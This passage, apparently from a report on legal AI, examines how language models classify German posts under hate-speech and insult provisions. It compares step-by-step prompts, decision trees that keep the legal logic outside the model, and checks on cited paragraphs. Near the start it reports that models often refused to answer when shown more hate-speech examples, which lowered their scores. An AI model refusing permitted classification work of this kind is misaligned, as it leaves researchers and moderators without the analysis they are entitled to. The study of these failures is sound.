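No model did better with separate steps than with the plain text. Adding definitions to the steps improved results for all four models, probably because the printed step prompt refers to inciting hatred "according to the legal definition" but does not include that definition. Results were poor with examples alone, partly because the models often refused to answer after seeing more hate speech.

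The models judged some steps far better than others. On calls for violence, Command R+ scored .31 and Qwen 2 .58, and definitions raised these scores to .52 and .68. On incitement to hatred, neither model scored above .05 with any version of the steps. Scores on insults and slander were no better, and those on disparagement reached .17 at most.

Errors on a few steps can make the verdict wrong, since one kind of conduct is enough to make a post punishable. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" to each of five conduct questions for 10 percent of harmless posts. If the mistakes are independent, it will flag 1 − .9⁵, or 41 percent, of those posts. The question about the target group would not filter out many of them, because the students wrote nearly all the posts as attacks on a group. This may be why Qwen 2 recognised violence fairly well but scored only .20 overall. Checking this would require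 the share of "yes" answers at each step.

Laypeople did benefit from yes/no questions, scoring .48, compared with .31 with the statute alone. Their questions included definitions and examples, so the fairest comparison is with the last row of the table, where only Llama 3.1 came close to their score.

Ludwig and colleagues got better results with one change to the steps. Instead of asking the model to put the target into a legal category, they asked it to copy out the words for the target and then compared those words with a list of groups. Agreement on the target rose from .15 to .34 for Command R+ and from .31 to .51 for Qwen 2. The list contained all the target groups in the dataset, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would, but it seems sensible to have the model read the post and to settle the legal category with a fixed list.

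At best, then, steps help when the model misapplies a relevant provision. They might help more when the provision is irrelevant, because a question like "Did anyone enter a building without permission?" is easy to answer about a post. § 1000 has no elements to ask about, so whoever writes the questions would discover the problem before prompting the model.

### Two contests in which steps did better

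For the 2025 edition of GermEval, a series of contests in processing German text, Ludwig and Altmann's *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025* had three models sort tweets into calls to overthrow the government, agitation, legitimate criticism and everything else. On 200 posts, the average F1 score was .38 when the prompt only described the categories and .47 when it split the task into three yes/no questions. Asking the model to think step by step gave .53, and adding solved examples gave .54. The best single result was .57, compared with .71 for the contest winner.

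The gain from splitting the task is less certain than it looks because the two published tables are inconsistent. The test set had 50 posts per category, so a model's average recall should equal the share of posts it classified correctly. The tables agree for three of the four kinds of prompt, but for the plain description, one implies .37 and the other gives .49. If .49 is right, splitting the task did not increase the share of correct answers, because the split prompt also scored .49.

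The rule that combines the three answers is also odd. As printed, it counts a post that criticises the state without violence or propaganda as agitation, and propaganda without a negative attitude as criticism. The labels are presumably swapped only in the table, not in the program, because the models classified 59 percent of the criticism posts correctly. A mistake like this in the program would have produced wrong verdicts even if every answer had been right.

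About half of the harmless posts that every model got wrong under every prompt called for violence, as in "Someone should shoot him!", but not clearly against the government. The models apparently responded to the call for violence without applying the condition about its target.

The 2026 contest offers better evidence. Gnadt and colleagues split insult and defamation into six questions, starting with whether the post has a target whose honour the law protects and whether it disparages that target. If an answer settles the case, the program skips the remaining questions. The table gives the macro F1 scores for prompts without solved examples.

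| Prompt | Gemma-4 26B | Gemma-4 E4B | Qwen3.5 9B | EuroLLM 22B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and titles of the provisions | .630 | .525 | .509 | .169 | .458 |
| Short description of the offences | .674 | .597 | .541 | .222 | .509 |
| Six steps in one prompt | .676 | .420 | .558 | .211 | .466 |
| Six separate prompts | .652 | .588 | .598 | .358 | .549 |

Giving the six steps in separate prompts worked better than using numbers and titles for every model. Putting all six steps into one prompt helped much less on average, so part of the benefit seems to come from making the model answer one question at a time. With solved examples included, separate prompts were still the best on average (.592 against .534 for numbers and titles), although Gemma-4 26B did better with all the steps in one prompt.

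Splitting also has a drawback. Gemma-4 26B often responded to the first question with a request for more information instead of an answer, because it's unclear who a post targets when it only uses "they". This happened with about 650 of the 3,263 tweets, and Gnadt and colleagues left those out of the score.

A better procedure greatly reduced GPT-5.5's over-flagging. Given only numbers and titles, the model caught every punishable tweet, but just 19 percent of the tweets it flagged were punishable. Given the share of punishable tweets, this implies that it flagged about two thirds of the set. With separate steps and solved examples, it flagged about 23 percent of the set and still caught three quarters of the punishable tweets. The steps and examples were added together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

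Steps worked here but not for § 130(1), and any of four differences could explain why. Each of the six questions includes a definition, which fits the earlier finding that definitions help. The prompts are independent, so a wrong answer doesn't become part of the next question. The models are also newer, and the offences are different.

### Putting the legal logic outside the model

In the Rulemapping study of May 2026, von Cossel went further and did not let the model give the verdict at all. The work is divided like this:

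1. A lawyer draws the provision as a tree. The first half of § 130(1) requires an attack, a protected target, and suitability for disturbing the public peace. An attack is either incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures.
2. For each question at the end of a branch, the lawyer writes a short guide based on court decisions and legal commentaries.
3. The model receives the post with one question and its guide, and answers yes or no.
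4. An ordinary program combines the answers with "and" and "or" until it reaches the top of the tree.

Von Cossel works through a post that calls Germans a subhuman race of "potatoes" and says they deserve to be wiped out. The post meets two of the three requirements because it calls for violence and Germans are a national group. On von Cossel's reading, it fails the third because a majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion, so the overall answer is "no". That reading is contestable, but a lawyer who disagrees can see which of the three answers to dispute.

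For comparison, von Cossel gave the same models a long prompt with the statute, the definitions and a prose description of how the elements fit together. The table covers 868 posts on which two lay annotators agreed. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are punishable, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the method flags.

| Model | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall | Tree: precision | Tree: recall |
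|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | .49 | .69 | .86 | .89 |
| GPT-4o | .34 | .99 | .83 | .84 |
| o1 | .36 | 1.00 | .80 | .82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .37 | .93 | .48 | .91 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .37 | .94 | .75 | .50 |
| GPT-5 mini | .29 | 1.00 | .73 | .14 |

The tree improved precision for every model, and three of them reached at least .80 on both precision and recall. Since the long prompt contained the same legal material, the gain must come mostly from the procedure. But DeepSeek V3 still flagged too many posts, GPT-OSS 120B missed half of the punishable ones, and GPT-5 mini missed 86 percent of them. The study's summary gives only the range for the three models that reached .80.

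Because the tree joins the required elements with "and", it classifies a post as punishable only if the model answers "yes" to every one. If a model correctly answers "yes" to each of three elements 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will find only 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the punishable posts. A model that rarely answers "yes" when asked whether a post could disturb the public peace will find almost none.

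A legal expert had labelled 102 of the posts, nine of them as punishable. With the tree, GPT-4o found eight of the nine and raised five false alarms. With the long prompt, it found all nine but raised 22 false alarms. Kappa was .70 with the tree and .36 with the long prompt. With so few punishable posts, though, one more miss would change these results noticeably. GPT-5 mini found none of the nine.

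The labels may be slightly biased towards the tree because the procedure that produced them is much the same as Rulemapping. The lay annotators answered questions about 15 elements, and a fixed rule turned their answers into a verdict. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, and the experiments used a commercial version of the method, so an independent repeat would be useful.

Studies in other fields of law have had similar results. In tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) found that language models handled changes of wording well but were unstable when reasoning about new combinations of rules. Systems that used formal software to apply the rules were more robust. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) had models argue as prosecution and defence and propose statutes, which a logic program then checked against the facts. It reports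 that this method chose statutes better and reached more accurate verdicts than language models alone.

For a relevant provision that a model misapplies, the tree is therefore the most promising remedy, provided that someone tests the particular model first. It should also handle an irrelevant provision well. If the prompt cites § 324, the program loads the tree for water pollution, and a hateful post can get a "yes" only if the model answers that someone polluted water. If the prompt cites § 1000, the program would find no tree and give no verdict. But a missing tree doesn't prove that the provision doesn't exist, because nobody may have drawn the tree yet.

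A legal researcher spent about three hours drawing the tree for § 130(1), then another four or five refining it on some 50 other posts. *Embedding Doctrinal Evaluation Logic in Legal AI* (Herrmann and Breitinger, 2026) describes a more ambitious design, which covers the order in which German lawyers examine any offence, including what happens when an element fails and only an attempt remains. Most of these rules are not in the code, so a researcher had to extract them from a textbook. After about 61 hours, the researcher had covered 134 of its 632 pages and the model contained 272 rules. Nobody has yet built or tested a working system based on it.

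### Checking that the provision exists

A program can look up a cited paragraph in a register before the model answers. This is a good remedy for § 1000 if the register is complete.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much the measured rate of invented citations can depend on the register used to check them. Four models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and a program looked up every article they cited in a register compiled from court decisions. Using an early version of the register, which contained about 467,000 citations, the program classed 15 to 21 percent of the models' citations as invented. Ten weeks later, the register had grown to 331 million citations, and the measured rate for the same answers was between 0.1 and 1.1 percent.

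Ovcharov also examined 54 articles that the small register had flagged in answers from a fifth system, a legal chatbot with a search function. All 54 were real. In one answer about customs offences, the register rejected all six articles of the chapter on that subject.

The reason is that a register built from court decisions contains only what courts have cited. If it holds a random share p of all citations, an article that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability

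1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The small register contained about 0.14 percent of the citations in the large one. At that rate, an article with 1,000 citations has a 75 percent chance of appearing, and one with 100 citations has a 13 percent chance. A German register of this kind would very probably include § 130 but could easily lack § 300, in which case a program relying on it would wrongly report that § 300 doesn't exist.

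The large register flagged only four articles. Two had numbers beyond the end of their codes, much like § 1000. One was real, but no court decision in the register had cited it. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, whose number is within the Labour Code's range but appears in no available edition. It may have been repealed.

To check whether a provision exists in a single code, the official text is a better source than any collection of judgments. The table of contents of the German Criminal Code, for example, shows that it has no § 1000. But the program must first know which date matters and which code the user means, since the Civil Code does have a § 1000. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) describes a system that traced 67,868 citations in legal answers. Most of them named no law, so the system had to infer the law from context. In 5,683 cases the article was absent from the version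 of the law that the system had selected, and in another 4,110 the system had no usable breakdown of that version into articles, but neither result shows that anyone invented the article.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter check than matching the number alone. During training, it rewards a model for citations whose name, number and quoted wording all match the official text. This would catch an answer that attributes a rule on online agitation to § 324, but not one that quotes § 324's actual rule on water pollution perfectly and then applies it to a post about refugees.

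*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) describes another check, which tests whether a search found the cited article and looks for words in the article that signal an exception. If the answer has overlooked an exception, the system labels the claim but does not correct it, because a rewrite might introduce a different error. The user can therefore still receive an answer that misapplies a real, relevant provision.

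All these programs check citations that a model writes, whereas the problem with § 1000 begins in the user's question. The same lookup would work there, and one could combine it with the other remedies in this order:

1. Identify the code, the paragraph and the date. If they are unclear, ask the user.
2. Look the paragraph up in the official text. If it isn't there, say so and give no verdict.
3. If it is there, go through its elements one at a time, with a definition for each, and let a program combine the answers.
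4. If an element is missing, name it, and suggest a provision that might fit better.

The last step requires searching for suitable provisions based on the facts. Herrmann and Breitinger begin their procedure with such a search, which doesn't use the section number the user cited. This search would find § 130 for a hateful post even if the user had asked about trespass under § 123. The reply would still have to say that § 123 does not apply.
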